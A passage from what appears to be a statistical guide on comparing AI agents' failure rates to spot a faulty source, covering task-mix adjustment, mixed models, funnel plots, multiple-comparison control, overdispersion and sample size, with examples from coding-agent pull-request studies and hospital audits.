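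A ratio near 1 can also hide a fault that affects only one kind of task. If X's failure rate on easy tasks doubled to 40%, it would have 136 failures against an expected 128, a ratio of 1.06. The ratio on easy tasks alone would be 2, so it helps to check the ratio for each kind of task as well as the total.

### Giving every source equivalent tasks

The best remedy for unequal tasks is to give every source the same ones, which is possible in a test. This also makes the comparison more precise. If vendors X and Y each attempt the same 100 hard and 100 easy tasks, the expected gap between them is 10 points. The standard error of that gap is 5.0 points if the tester ignores the kinds of task and 4.1 if they compare the vendors within each kind. Matching the results task by task can reduce the standard error further.

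Tasks are easier for a source that has already seen them. In December 2025, HAL announced on its leaderboard page, *TAU-bench Airline*, that it had removed a third scaffold, Few-Shot, because the scaffold's file of worked demonstrations contained tasks from the test set. Task conditions can also differ between sources. Liu notes that Tool-Calling puts the airline's policy in its opening instructions, while the Generalist has to open a file to read it, and that the two scaffolds have different step limits.

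Each live job arrives only once, so vendors can't all do the same one, but the operator can assign each job to a vendor at random. Random assignment balances the kinds of task on average, including differences that nobody recorded, which the statistical corrections can't adjust for. Some imbalance remains by chance. If half of all jobs are hard, the share of hard jobs among a vendor's 200 will typically be off by 3.5 percentage points, which changes the failure rate by about 1.9 points at X's rates. The ordinary standard error already allows for this.

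Random assignment only works if staff follow it. If they move difficult jobs from Y to X after the draw, Y's results will improve even though its work hasn't. The operator should count each job against the vendor that the draw selected, even if another vendor finished it. Random assignment also puts users at risk, because a vendor already under suspicion keeps getting its full share of jobs until the test ends.

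### Five coding agents compared by task type

Often the runs have already happened, so neither remedy is possible. The tester can then stratify, which means comparing sources within each kind of task, as in the table for X and Y. The AIDev dataset provides an example with real vendors. It contains pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) that coding agents submitted on GitHub. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge each one, and researchers treat a merge as a success. This is a rough measure of quality, because maintainers can merge bad code and reject good code.

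The agents do different kinds of work. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced the dataset, found that new features made up over 40% of the pull requests from Cursor and from Claude Code, while the mix of tasks for Codex and Devin was closer to that of human developers. Acceptance rates also vary with the type of task. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, found that maintainers accepted 84% of routine maintenance changes and 55% of performance improvements.

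Yet task type explains very little of the difference in acceptance rates between these agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) lists the number of pull requests and the acceptance rate for each agent and task type. If each agent's rates are applied to the combined task mix of all five agents, no agent's overall rate changes by more than half a percentage point. The last column below shows the results of Pinna and colleagues' analysis of a filtered version of the same data.

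| Agent | Acceptance rate, own task mix | Acceptance rate, common task mix | Acceptance rate, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 83% | 78% |
| Cursor | 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 59% | 72% |
| Devin | 54% | 53% | 62% |
| Copilot | 43% | 43% | 68% |

Pinna and colleagues kept only closed pull requests in projects with permissive licences, and only if someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on them. That left 44% of Copilot's pull requests but only 9% of Codex's, because people seldom comment on Codex's work. Codex's lead over Copilot shrank from 40 points to 10, and Copilot overtook Devin. The choice of which pull requests to count changed the comparison far more than the task mix did. A low graded fraction distorts comparisons in a similar way, and in both cases the first step is to compare how many of each source's runs entered the analysis.

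Stratification reversed several comparisons in the filtered data. Codex had the highest acceptance rate overall, but Claude Code led on documentation and new features, and both Cursor and Devin beat Codex on changes to software tests, Devin by 65% to 60%. These reversals are weak evidence that those agents are better at such work. Pinna and colleagues ran 64 comparisons, and only six were significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All six were for bug fixes or new features, and none reversed the overall order. In the unfiltered data, Codex led Devin on changes to tests by 84% to 50%.

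The period covered can also affect a comparison. Over each agent's full period in the filtered data, Copilot's acceptance rate was 6 percentage points higher than Devin's. In the 11 weeks that all five agents had in common, both had a rate of 68%. Devin's rate had risen over its 32 active weeks, so its older results lowered its average.

### A regression with terms for task and source

Stratifying by several fields at once soon leaves too few runs in each group. A regression model uses all the runs together and estimates separate effects for the source and the task. A common form is

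log( p / (1 − p) ) = m + a_source + b_task

where p is the probability that a particular source fails a particular task. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure. It can take any value, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1. On the right, m is the general level, a_source is how much worse or better the source is than average, and b_task is the difficulty of the task. In a mixed model, some of the terms are treated as random draws from a distribution whose spread the model estimates. Usually these are the task terms, so the model can cope with hundreds of tasks that each have only a few runs.

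With one term for difficulty (hard or easy) and one for the vendor, the model estimates that Y's odds of failure are about 1.8 times X's. That estimate is only about 1.8 standard errors from no difference, while the ratio of observed to expected failures was 3.5 standard errors away. The ratio treated the reference rates as known, but the model estimates them from these 400 runs, which include only 40 hard runs by Y and 40 easy runs by X. A tester who uses the ratio with reference rates based on few runs will overstate the evidence.

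NIST AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a wider population of questions, and recommends considering generalised linear mixed models. The report's model estimates a capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models that answered three sets of questions. When its assumptions fit the data, it estimated accuracy on the wider population correctly and with narrower error bars than simpler methods.

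NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, shows that the usual standard error for a simple average is too large if the question is only how well a model does on a fixed set of tasks. A tester who uses it to check whether one vendor is worse on the same 200 tasks may therefore miss a real difference. The report also shows that human difficulty ratings for questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, had little to do with how difficult they were for the models. Sorting tasks into "hard" and "easy" by human judgement could therefore leave much of the difference in task mix uncorrected. Estimating difficulty from the results of other agents would be safer. These were question-and-answer tests, though, so they don't show how well the method works for agents that take many steps.

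*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used a mixed model that changed the ranking of coding agents. The study analysed AIDev pull requests in Python projects. Its model had terms for the agent and the stage of its use, and a random term for the project, because some projects accept far more pull requests than others.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Model's estimate |
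|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |

Claude Code moves ahead of Codex, and Cursor ahead of Copilot, but neither new lead is statistically significant. The data therefore support the claim that Codex's lead is no longer clear much better than the claim that Claude Code is best. The two percentage columns also measure slightly different things. The raw rate is for the average pull request, while the model's estimate is for a pull request in a typical project, so a few projects with thousands of easily accepted Codex changes count for less in the estimate.

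Other evidence suggests that the project is the right thing to adjust for. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes by coding agents. Projects that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. No measured property of the fixes made as much difference. For an operator, the equivalent of a project would be the customer or queue that a job came from.

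### Estimates from small samples

Runs by advanced agents can be expensive, so a tester may have fewer than 20 for some sources. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework for such cases. It uses hierarchical models, which assume that the sources' rates come from a common distribution, and that the rates of related tasks do too. Each estimate then draws on the others, which is called partial pooling. The framework is Bayesian, meaning that the analyst states in advance which values are plausible and then updates that judgment with the data.

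In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed results from four language models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for general assistants, with ten attempts per task. The number of results per model ranged from 789 to 4,664. Their statistical model had terms for the language model, difficulty level, reasoning effort and individual task. Most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, which an ordinary binomial model fits badly. A beta-binomial model, which lets the probability of success vary more from task to task, fitted better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agents.

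Task mix can also affect the figures within a single source. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions correctly and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because most were about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at about 65%, halfway between the coding and reasoning scores. This estimate gives the two tasks equal weight, and whether that is better than the plain average depends on what Claude will be used for.

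Partial pooling makes estimates more stable by pulling unusual ones towards the group, and this can hide the source that a tester is looking for. In a simple version, the model keeps a fraction

t² / (t² + s²)

of a source's distance from the group average, where t is the usual spread of the sources' true rates and s is the standard error of this source's rate. Suppose that healthy agents' true failure rates vary by about 2 points around 60%. The faulty agent failed 75% of its 200 runs, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The model keeps about 30% of the 15-point difference and estimates a failure rate of about 64.5%. With only 20 runs, it would estimate 60.6%. This may be a sensible prediction if serious faults are very rare, but as a way of finding faults it's nearly useless. The tester should also check how far each source's raw result lies from what the model predicted for it.

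The framework's rule for declaring two sources equivalent is also risky for detecting anomalies. Luettgau and colleagues treat performance as equivalent if the narrower of two uncertainty intervals lies entirely within the wider one. An agent with 14 failures in 20 runs has an interval of roughly 48% to 85% if its failure rate is estimated separately. A healthy agent with 120 failures in 200 runs has one of about 53% to 67%. The rule would call them equivalent, although the first agent's true failure rate could easily be 75% and 20 runs are too few to tell.

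### What adjustment cannot repair

Every adjustment relies on recorded fields, and one correction may reveal the need for another. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared AIDev pull requests whose commit messages credit a co-author with those whose messages don't. Maintainers merged 54% of the first group and 80% of the second, so human help seemed to do harm. Within Copilot and Devin, however, pull requests that credited a co-author were merged more often, by 41 and 34 percentage points respectively. Codex caused the reversal because it supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and almost never credited a co-author.

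Splitting the results by agent could have led to a second wrong conclusion, that human help does a lot of good. When Yu, Wang and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap fell to 2 points. Copilot's stayed at 36, but it fell to 5 among pull requests with more than one commit (a saved set of changes). Many of Copilot's uncredited pull requests were single-commit drafts. Only 38 of them had several commits, so a moderate effect could still have gone unnoticed.

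Adjustment also cannot compare sources that have no tasks in common. If X had received only hard tasks and Y only easy ones, a model could still estimate a difference between them, but the estimate would come from its assumptions. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with more data, shows a milder form of this problem. Whether a pull request credits a co-author depends so strongly on the agent that few pull requests have a good counterpart in the other group. Excluding those without one cut the sample from 71,677 to between 36,599 and 11,678, depending on how strict the rule was. The estimated effect of crediting a co-author changed from −1.3 to +1.7 points, and none of the estimates was distinguishable from zero.

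The same difficulty arises when a project or customer uses only one agent. A high failure rate could then come from the agent or from the work, and the tester can't tell which from those runs alone. If the tester gives every customer its own fixed term, that term absorbs the whole difference and any fault in the agent disappears from the results.

Adjustment can also hide a real fault if the tester adjusts for something that the fault caused. Suppose that runs which reach the step limit fail 90% of the time and other runs fail 50% of the time. A healthy agent reaches the limit in 50 of 200 runs and fails 60% overall. A fault makes one agent repeat the same steps, so it reaches the limit in 125 of 200 runs and fails 75% overall. If the tester adjusts for reaching the limit, as if it were a kind of task, the expected number of failures is 125 × 0.9 + 75 × 0.5 = 150. The faulty agent failed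 150 times, so its ratio of actual to expected failures is 1.00, the same as the healthy agent's.

The fields that are safe to adjust for are those set before the source began work, such as the task, the customer and the time of arrival. Run length, cost, the number of tool calls and the number of commits all depend partly on what the agent did. Yu, Liu and Zhang built a version of their merge predictor that used only information available when the pull request was created, and it was less accurate than the version that also used later information. The lower accuracy is acceptable for detecting a faulty source, because the later information may partly predict the fault itself.

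## Setting limits beyond which a source counts as unusual

Once the figures are comparable, the tester has to decide how far a source's failure rate can be from the baseline before it needs investigating. No single distance works for every source, because a rate based on 50 runs varies by chance much more than one based on 800. Health regulators have the same problem with hospitals of different sizes, and a common solution is the funnel plot. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes it along with other methods used by English regulators.

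In a funnel plot, each source is a point. Its height is the failure rate, and its horizontal position is the number of runs. A horizontal line marks the target, which can be the average of all the sources or a standard set from outside. Control limits above and below the line show how far a healthy source could stray by chance. They get closer together as the number of runs grows, which gives the plot its funnel shape. For pass/fail results, the limits are

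p ± z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the baseline failure rate, n is the source's number of runs and z sets how strict the limits are. With z = 1.96, a healthy source falls outside the limits 5% of the time, and with z = 3.09 it does so 0.2% of the time. These are the 95% and 99.8% limits. At a baseline of 60% they are as follows.

| Runs | 95% limits | 99.8% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46% to 74% | 39% to 81% |
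| 200 | 53% to 67% | 49% to 71% |
| 800 | 57% to 63% | 55% to 65% |

The faulty agent, at 75% of 200 runs, is well outside the 99.8% limits. With the same failure rate over 50 runs, it would be inside those limits but just outside the 95% limits.

Many audits use both sets of limits. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance*, call a poor result beyond the 95% limits an alert and one beyond the 99.8% limits an alarm. An alert prompts a conversation with the hospital, while an alarm may start a formal review. The same division makes sense for agents, because collecting another few hundred runs from an agent at the alert level is a minor step compared with suspending a vendor.

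The formula uses the baseline's failure rate for p, even when the source's own rate is quite different. The standard error must be that of a healthy source because the limits are used to judge how surprising the result would be from such a source. A confidence interval around the source's own rate uses a different standard error and can lead to a different conclusion about a source near the limits.

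The formula is also an approximation. Manktelow and Seaton (2012) point out in *Specifying the Probability Characteristics of Funnel Plot Control Limits* that limits can't have an exact chosen false-alarm rate, because failures come in whole numbers. At a 60% baseline this hardly matters, since a healthy agent with 50 runs falls outside the 99.8% limits 0.21% of the time, close to the intended 0.2%. At a 2% baseline, the same agent would cross the upper limit 0.32% of the time, about three times the intended 0.1%, so the tester should calculate the limits from the binomial distribution.

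Another approximation makes the limits too wide when baseline failure rates are high. Testers who have adjusted for task mix will plot the ratio of observed to expected failures, and the usual hospital formula for that ratio treats deaths as a Poisson count, whose variance equals its mean. That works well when 2% of patients die. But the faulty agent has 120 expected failures, and the Poisson formula puts its upper 99.8% limit at 154, so an agent with 150 failures would not be flagged. The binomial formula would flag it, because its limit is 141. Testers who use hospital software for agents therefore need to know which formula it uses.

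The limits are also meant for checking a fixed set of runs once. *Detection and management of outliers for national clinical audits* (2017), guidance from the UK's Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP), covers batches of data from a defined period and excludes continuous monitoring.

### Many sources, many chances of a false alarm

If all 20 agents are healthy, the chance that at least one falls outside its 95% limits is

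1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If the results of 20 agents are independent and differ only by chance, the probability that at least one falls outside 99.8% limits is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. With 95% limits it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a tester using those limits would flag at least one agent most of the time even when none is unusual.

The Bonferroni correction gives nearly the same limits. It divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of comparisons, so a 5% chance over 20 agents allows 0.25% for each. But 99.8% limits are too loose for some searches. If the tester splits the results by agent and server pool, as in the earlier example with 200 cells, the chance of at least one false alarm is back up to 33%.

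With hundreds of sources, Bonferroni limits become so wide that they miss real faults. Pavlou and colleagues suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sources. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example where this share matters, the American hospital rating system HealthGrades. Using 90% limits, it gave one star to hospitals significantly worse than expected and five stars to those significantly better. About 10% to 15% of hospitals got one star and a similar share got five. Chance alone would put 5% in each group, so between a third and a half of these ratings were probably wrong.

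The Benjamini-Hochberg method is the usual way to limit the share of flagged sources that are false alarms. The tester first calculates a p-value for each source, which is the probability that a healthy source would be at least as far from the baseline. The tester then sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × q/m, where q is the acceptable share of false alarms. Finally, the tester finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that source and every source before it.

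Suppose that five of the 20 agents failed 150, 140, 138, 137 and 134 of their 200 runs, and the other 15 each failed between 110 and 130. Here is how the method works with q at 10%.

| Failures | p-value | Threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 140 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 138 | 0.009 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 137 | 0.014 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 134 | 0.043 | 0.025 | No |

A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would use a threshold of 0.005 throughout and flag only the first two agents. The 99.8% limits would flag only the first. If just one agent is faulty, Bonferroni and false discovery rate control give nearly the same result, because both compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold. Controlling the false discovery rate is worthwhile when several sources may be faulty and a false alarm does little harm.

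A practical drawback of this method is that each source's threshold depends on the other sources' results. A vendor could be flagged one month and not the next with the same figures. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found this hard to justify to a general audience. In their hospital surveillance, keeping false alarms below 10% usually led to a threshold near p = 0.001 in the bad direction, so the regulator fixed the threshold at that value, which is equivalent to the upper 99.8% limit.

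### When healthy sources really do differ

The limits so far assume that every healthy source has the same true failure rate, which is rarely quite right. Agents may differ slightly in strength, and no adjustment for task mix is perfect. These small differences matter more as the number of runs grows. Suppose healthy agents' true failure rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 800 runs each, the chance that at least one of 20 healthy agents falls outside the 99.8% limits is 59%, instead of the 4% it would be if their true rates were identical. With 20,000 runs each, about 60% of healthy agents would fall outside.

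*Detecting and Visualizing Outliers in Provider Profiling Using Funnel Plots* (Hirsch, Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues, 2018) reports severe overdispersion in how often 56 German neurology and psychiatry practices prescribed drugs from the least recommended category. About a quarter of the practices were above the upper limits, even after adjustment for patients' age, sex and health.

To measure overdispersion, the tester calculates each source's distance from the baseline in standard errors, squares it, and averages the squares across sources. The result, φ, should be close to 1 if chance explains all the variation. With 56 practices, it should stay below about 1.38, but Hirsch and colleagues got 32.

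One correction multiplies the variance by φ, which gives limits of

p ± z × √( φ × p(1 − p) / n )

This suits data in which each source's runs contain less information than the same number of independent runs would, for instance because tasks were repeated. Miller found clustered standard errors up to three times the naive ones, which would correspond to a φ of up to about 9.

The other correction adds a fixed amount of variance, t², for real differences between healthy sources:

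p ± z × √( p(1 − p) / n + t² )

Here t is the standard deviation of the healthy sources' true rates. If every source has the same number of runs, the tester can estimate t² by subtracting the variance expected from chance from the variance of the observed rates. The table shows the upper 99.8% limit under each correction, with φ chosen so that the two limits are equal at 200 runs.

| Runs | No correction | Multiplied, φ = 1.33 | Added, t = 2 points |
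|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.4% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| 200 | 70.7% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 65.4% | 66.2% | 68.2% |
| 20,000 | 61.1% | 61.2% | 66.3% |

As the number of runs grows, the limits keep approaching the baseline if the variance is multiplied, but stay at least about 6 points away if variance is added. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend adding, because the spread of points on real funnel plots often stops narrowing for large hospitals. In Hirsch and colleagues' study, adding variance reduced the number of outlying practices to three.

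Widening the limits is not always the right response to overdispersion, which can also come from poor adjustment for task mix or from real faults in many of the sources. A tester who finds a φ of 32 should check whether the records are missing a field before widening the limits.

### How a correction can absorb the fault

The tester estimates φ or t from the same data that contain the faulty source. If that source is extreme enough, it inflates the estimate, which widens the limits so much that the source falls inside them.

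This happens in the example with 20 agents. Suppose the 19 healthy agents vary exactly as much as expected by chance, so no correction is needed. The faulty agent alone raises φ to 1.85, which looks like overdispersion. The average failure rate of all 20 agents is 60.75%, and the correction raises the upper 99.8% limit around it from 71.4% to 75.3%, so the faulty agent, at 75%, now falls within the limit. Adding variance instead raises the limit to 75.6%, with the same result.

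Spiegelhalter and colleagues show a plot comparing observed with expected deaths among adults admitted as emergencies to 168 English hospital trusts in the third quarter of 2006. Mid Staffordshire was inside the 99.8% limits when the correction multiplied the variance, but outside them when it added to the variance. An investigation that began in March 2008 concluded that the trust had sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. This is only one trust, picked with hindsight, but it shows that a reasonable-looking correction can hide a serious problem.

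The standard protection is Winsorising, which replaces the most extreme values with less extreme ones before the tester estimates φ. At 10% for 20 agents, the tester sets the two highest distances equal to the third highest, and the two lowest equal to the third lowest. In the example, this would typically reduce φ to about 0.7, so the limits need no widening and the faulty agent is outside them again. Winsorised values vary less than the originals, so the method tends to underestimate φ somewhat. It also stops working when there are more faulty sources at one end than values it replaces there. If four of the 20 agents were faulty and all had high distances, two would keep their full influence.

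Pavlou and colleagues also mention the option of setting the tolerable variation from historical data or expert judgement and publishing it before the analysis. For agents, this is probably the better choice if a trusted earlier period exists, because a current fault can't affect a figure the tester has already set.

### Three models on the same hospitals

A common-mean model assumes that all healthy sources share one true rate, while a random-effects model gives each source its own, as the hierarchical models described earlier do. Pavlou and colleagues compared the two approaches on three years of heart audits from England and Wales. One audit covered 97,173 cardiac operations at 41 hospitals, with a death rate of 1.8%. The other covered 262,035 procedures to open blocked coronary arteries at 88 hospitals, with a death rate of 2.7%.

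They tried a common-mean model with multiplied variance and two random-effects models. Of the random-effects models, the Normal-Poisson model uses each hospital's total observed and expected deaths, while the logistic model uses individual patients' records. The numbers in the table identify the hospitals that fell outside the 95% limits.

| | Common mean, corrected | Normal-Poisson | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
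| Cardiac surgery, worse than expected | 2 | None | None |
| Cardiac surgery, better than expected | 6 | 6, 16 | 6 |
| Coronary procedures, worse than expected | 12, 44 | 44 | 12, 44 |
| Coronary procedures, better than expected | 10, 13 | 13, 36, 46, 58 | 10, 13, 36, 46, 58 |

All three models flagged hospital 6 in the surgery audit and hospitals 13 and 44 in the other audit. Only some of the models flagged the remaining seven. But the hospitals' distances from the average, measured in standard errors, were very similar under all three models, so the results differed mostly for hospitals near the limits. No hospital was above the upper 99.8% limit under any model.

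The corrections mattered more than the choice of model. The variance factors were 4.39 and 4.45, and without the corrections the common-mean model identified several more hospitals as unusual. Pavlou and colleagues prefer random-effects models when true rates probably differ, but their data can't show which model is best at finding bad hospitals, because nobody knows which of these hospitals were bad. They also estimated the variation between hospitals without protecting the random-effects models from outliers, so those models could have counted some outliers as normal variation. For a tester, a source that only one model flags is a reason to collect more runs before concluding that something is wrong with it.

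### Shrinkage and detection

Random-effects models usually report estimates shrunk by the partial pooling described earlier. With t at 2 points and the baseline's standard error of 3.46 points, the model reduces the faulty agent's 15-point distance to a quarter of its size, 3.75 points, and reports a failure rate of about 64%. The fraction kept was 30% in the earlier calculation because that used the agent's own, smaller standard error.

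*The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model* (Jones and Spiegelhalter, 2011) shows that shrinkage needn't hurt detection, because it affects the healthy agents too. Their observed rates typically lie √(3.46² + 2²) = 4 points from the average, and a quarter of that is 1 point. The faulty agent's shrunken estimate is therefore 3.75 times as far out as is typical for a healthy agent, the same ratio as without shrinkage (15/4). The fraction cancels out because it multiplies both the distance and its standard error.

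Dividing by the wrong standard error can hide a faulty agent. Statistical software often reports the standard error of the model's estimate of the agent's own true rate. Here that standard error is 1.73 points. Dividing 3.75 by 1.73 gives 2.2, and the faulty agent no longer crosses the 99.8% limit. This calculation tests whether the agent is worse than average, not whether it is too bad to belong with the healthy agents.

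With a lot of data, the same mistake produces false alarms instead. A healthy agent that fails 62% of 20,000 runs is almost certainly worse than average, by 5.7 of those standard errors, but healthy agents often differ from the average by 2 points. Jones and Spiegelhalter found both problems in real data. For infection rates at 163 English hospital trusts, where true rates varied a lot, testing against the average corrected for almost none of the overdispersion. For heart surgery at 37 New York hospitals, where true rates varied little, the same test missed a hospital with unusually low mortality that the other two methods had found.

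Shrunken estimates are still good predictions. The worst of 20 healthy agents was probably unlucky as well as slightly weak and will usually do better next time, so an operator deciding where to send next month's jobs should generally use the shrunken figure. But the model assumes that true rates follow a bell curve around the average, which makes a broken agent very improbable. If the agent is broken, the prediction of 64% is 11 points too low.

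Some statisticians have argued that shrinkage makes corrections for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Jones and Spiegelhalter argue that corrections are still needed when an analyst claims that particular providers are unusual, because each such claim can still be a false alarm.

### Outliers in the baseline

A faulty source also moves the average that the tester compares it with, as vendor Y did earlier. If a source supplies a share w of the runs and has a failure rate d points higher than the others, it is only (1 − w) × d points above the pooled rate. When d is 15, one of 20 agents with equal numbers of runs is 14.25 points above the pooled rate, but an agent that supplies half the runs is only 7.5 points above it.

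A leave-one-out baseline solves this by comparing each source with all the others. It works well for a single faulty source, but not always for two. Suppose five vendors have 200 runs each. Three of them fail 118, 120 and 122 runs, and the other two fail 150 each.

| Baseline | Failure rate | Distance of a faulty vendor, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| All five vendors | 66% | 2.7 |
| Leave one out | 63.75% | 3.0 |
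| Trimmed (highest and lowest vendor dropped) | 65.3% | 2.9 |
| Median vendor | 61% | 4.1 |

Only the median puts the faulty vendors beyond 3.09 standard errors. Leaving one vendor out or trimming one from each end still keeps the other faulty vendor in the baseline. With all five vendors in the baseline, the vendor with 118 failures falls below the lower 95% limit, so it looks suspiciously good. The 4.1 is somewhat too high because the calculation treats the median of five vendors as an exact baseline. Trimming works better with many sources and few faults, because the tester can drop several sources from each end and still have plenty left.

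None of these baselines helps if most of the sources share a fault. An audit of British HIV clinics by Michael, Gompels and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmarked performance charts using principal components analysis*, shows how to handle this. Clinics did badly overall on three checks recommended in national guidelines. On average, they had assessed fracture risk in 18% of eligible patients, measured bone density in 17% and given pneumococcal vaccinations to 25%. A clinic that had assessed fracture risk in only 18% of eligible patients would have looked normal next to its peers. The audit recommended an action plan for every clinic, and the researchers dropped the three measures from their comparisons between clinics.

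The guidelines revealed the problem because they set a standard that didn't depend on what other clinics did. A tester of AI agents needs a similarly independent standard, such as results from before the suspected change, a required success rate or a trusted reference.

### Differences inside the limits

A source inside its limits may still be worse than the others. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, tested this with 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive-care units from 2013 to 2023. They calculated each unit's ratio of observed to expected deaths for each year, which gave 877 results. Of these, 671 were inside the 95% limits, another 194 were inside 99.8% limits widened for overdispersion, and 12 were outside both.

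They then measured how much the units still differed, using the median odds ratio. For two patients with the same predicted risk in two randomly chosen units, this is the median ratio of the higher odds of death to the lower, and it is 1 if the units don't differ. Among the results inside the 95% limits it was 1.13, with a confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.16. Including everything inside the wider limits raised it to 1.20, and adding the 12 outliers raised it only to 1.21. So nearly all of the variation was among units that the widened limits treated as normal.

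For agents, an odds ratio of 1.13 is about the difference between failing 60% and 63% of runs. That difference is small, but some Dutch units were on the high side year after year without ever leaving the widened limits. Suppose an agent's true failure rate is 64% and the tester checks 200 new runs each month. The agent has about a 2% chance of crossing the upper 99.8% limit in any month and a 25% chance over a year. The year's 2,400 runs combined would put the agent 4 standard errors above the baseline.

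Termorshuizen and colleagues don't claim that the high-mortality units gave worse care. Their adjustment for patients' illness leaves out some relevant conditions, and they didn't investigate what caused the differences. Similarly, a persistent gap between two agents could come from differences in their tasks. Being inside the limits only means that the evidence against a source is weak, as it would be even for a bad source with few runs.

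Reducing a detailed measurement to pass or fail can also hide a difference. Kuhrij, van Zwet and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing feedback on performance measures*, studied how quickly 65 Dutch hospitals gave stroke patients a clot-dissolving drug. When they counted the patients who waited more than 50 minutes, 58 hospitals were inside the 95% limits, but 14 of those 58 had a median waiting time significantly longer than the national one. Patients at these 14 hospitals generally waited somewhat longer, but not many of them waited more than 50 minutes. Chance would explain only one or two of the 14, since about 1.6 of 65 hospitals should exceed the upper limit if none were truly slower.

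Agent evaluations often record measures besides pass or fail, such as the time taken, the number of steps or the share of tests passed. Setting limits around the median of one of these measures can reveal a decline before it changes the failure rate. But each extra measure adds another set of comparisons.

### Why a ranking is not enough

A simpler method is to rank the sources by failure rate and investigate the worst one, but statisticians have warned about such league tables since at least Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), who discussed their use for schools and hospitals.

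One problem with ranking agents is that one always comes last, even when nothing is wrong. If all 20 agents are healthy and have 200 runs each, the worst will fail about 66.5% of its runs on average and the best about 53.5%. A reader could easily take that 13-point gap to mean that the agents are very different, but a new set of runs would put them in a different order.

Rankings also don't account for the number of runs. Suppose ten healthy agents have 50 runs each and ten have 800. On average, the worst agent in the 50-run group will fail about 71% of its runs, compared with 63% for the worst in the 800-run group, so agents with 50 runs will usually be at both ends of the table. Suppose one of the agents with 800 runs then develops a fault and fails 68% of them. Its failure rate is 4.6 standard errors above the baseline and far outside its 99.8% limits, but a healthy agent with 50 runs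 will often rank as worse and be investigated first.

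## Choosing how many runs each source needs and which runs to read

A faulty source can stay inside its control limits because it has too few runs. The tester should therefore decide in advance how large a rise in the failure rate matters, and work out how many runs it takes to detect a rise of that size. A test's power is its chance of detecting a rise that exists, and statisticians commonly aim for 80%.

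Suppose that a healthy source fails at a rate p₀ and that a fault raises this to p₁. The tester flags the source if its observed failure rate is above the upper 99.8% limit, which is 3.09 standard errors above p₀. The faulty source's observed rate varies around p₁, so it exceeds the limit 80% of the time if p₁ is 0.84 of its own standard errors above the limit. That means

p₁ − p₀ = 3.09 × √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n ) + 0.84 × √( p₁(1 − p₁) / n )

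where n is the number of runs. Solving for n gives

n = ( 3.09 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₁ − p₀)²

| Rise in the failure rate | Runs needed, baseline 5% | Runs needed, baseline 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 343 | 1,467 |
| 10 points | 95 | 361 |
| 15 points | 46 | 157 |

Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes almost four times as many runs as detecting a rise from 5% to 15%, because a healthy source's results vary more at a 60% baseline. The formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed at low baselines, so the tester should use exact binomial limits there. These limits raise the number of runs needed at the 5% baseline from 95 to about 120, so the 60% baseline still needs about three times as many.

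Detecting a rise half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows the same pattern for comparisons between agents. Detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. In that paper, a "run" is apparently a pass through a whole benchmark.

In the example with 20 agents, 200 runs give the tester a 92% chance of catching the agent that fails 75% of the time. If the fault had raised its failure rate to only 70%, the chance would be 41%.

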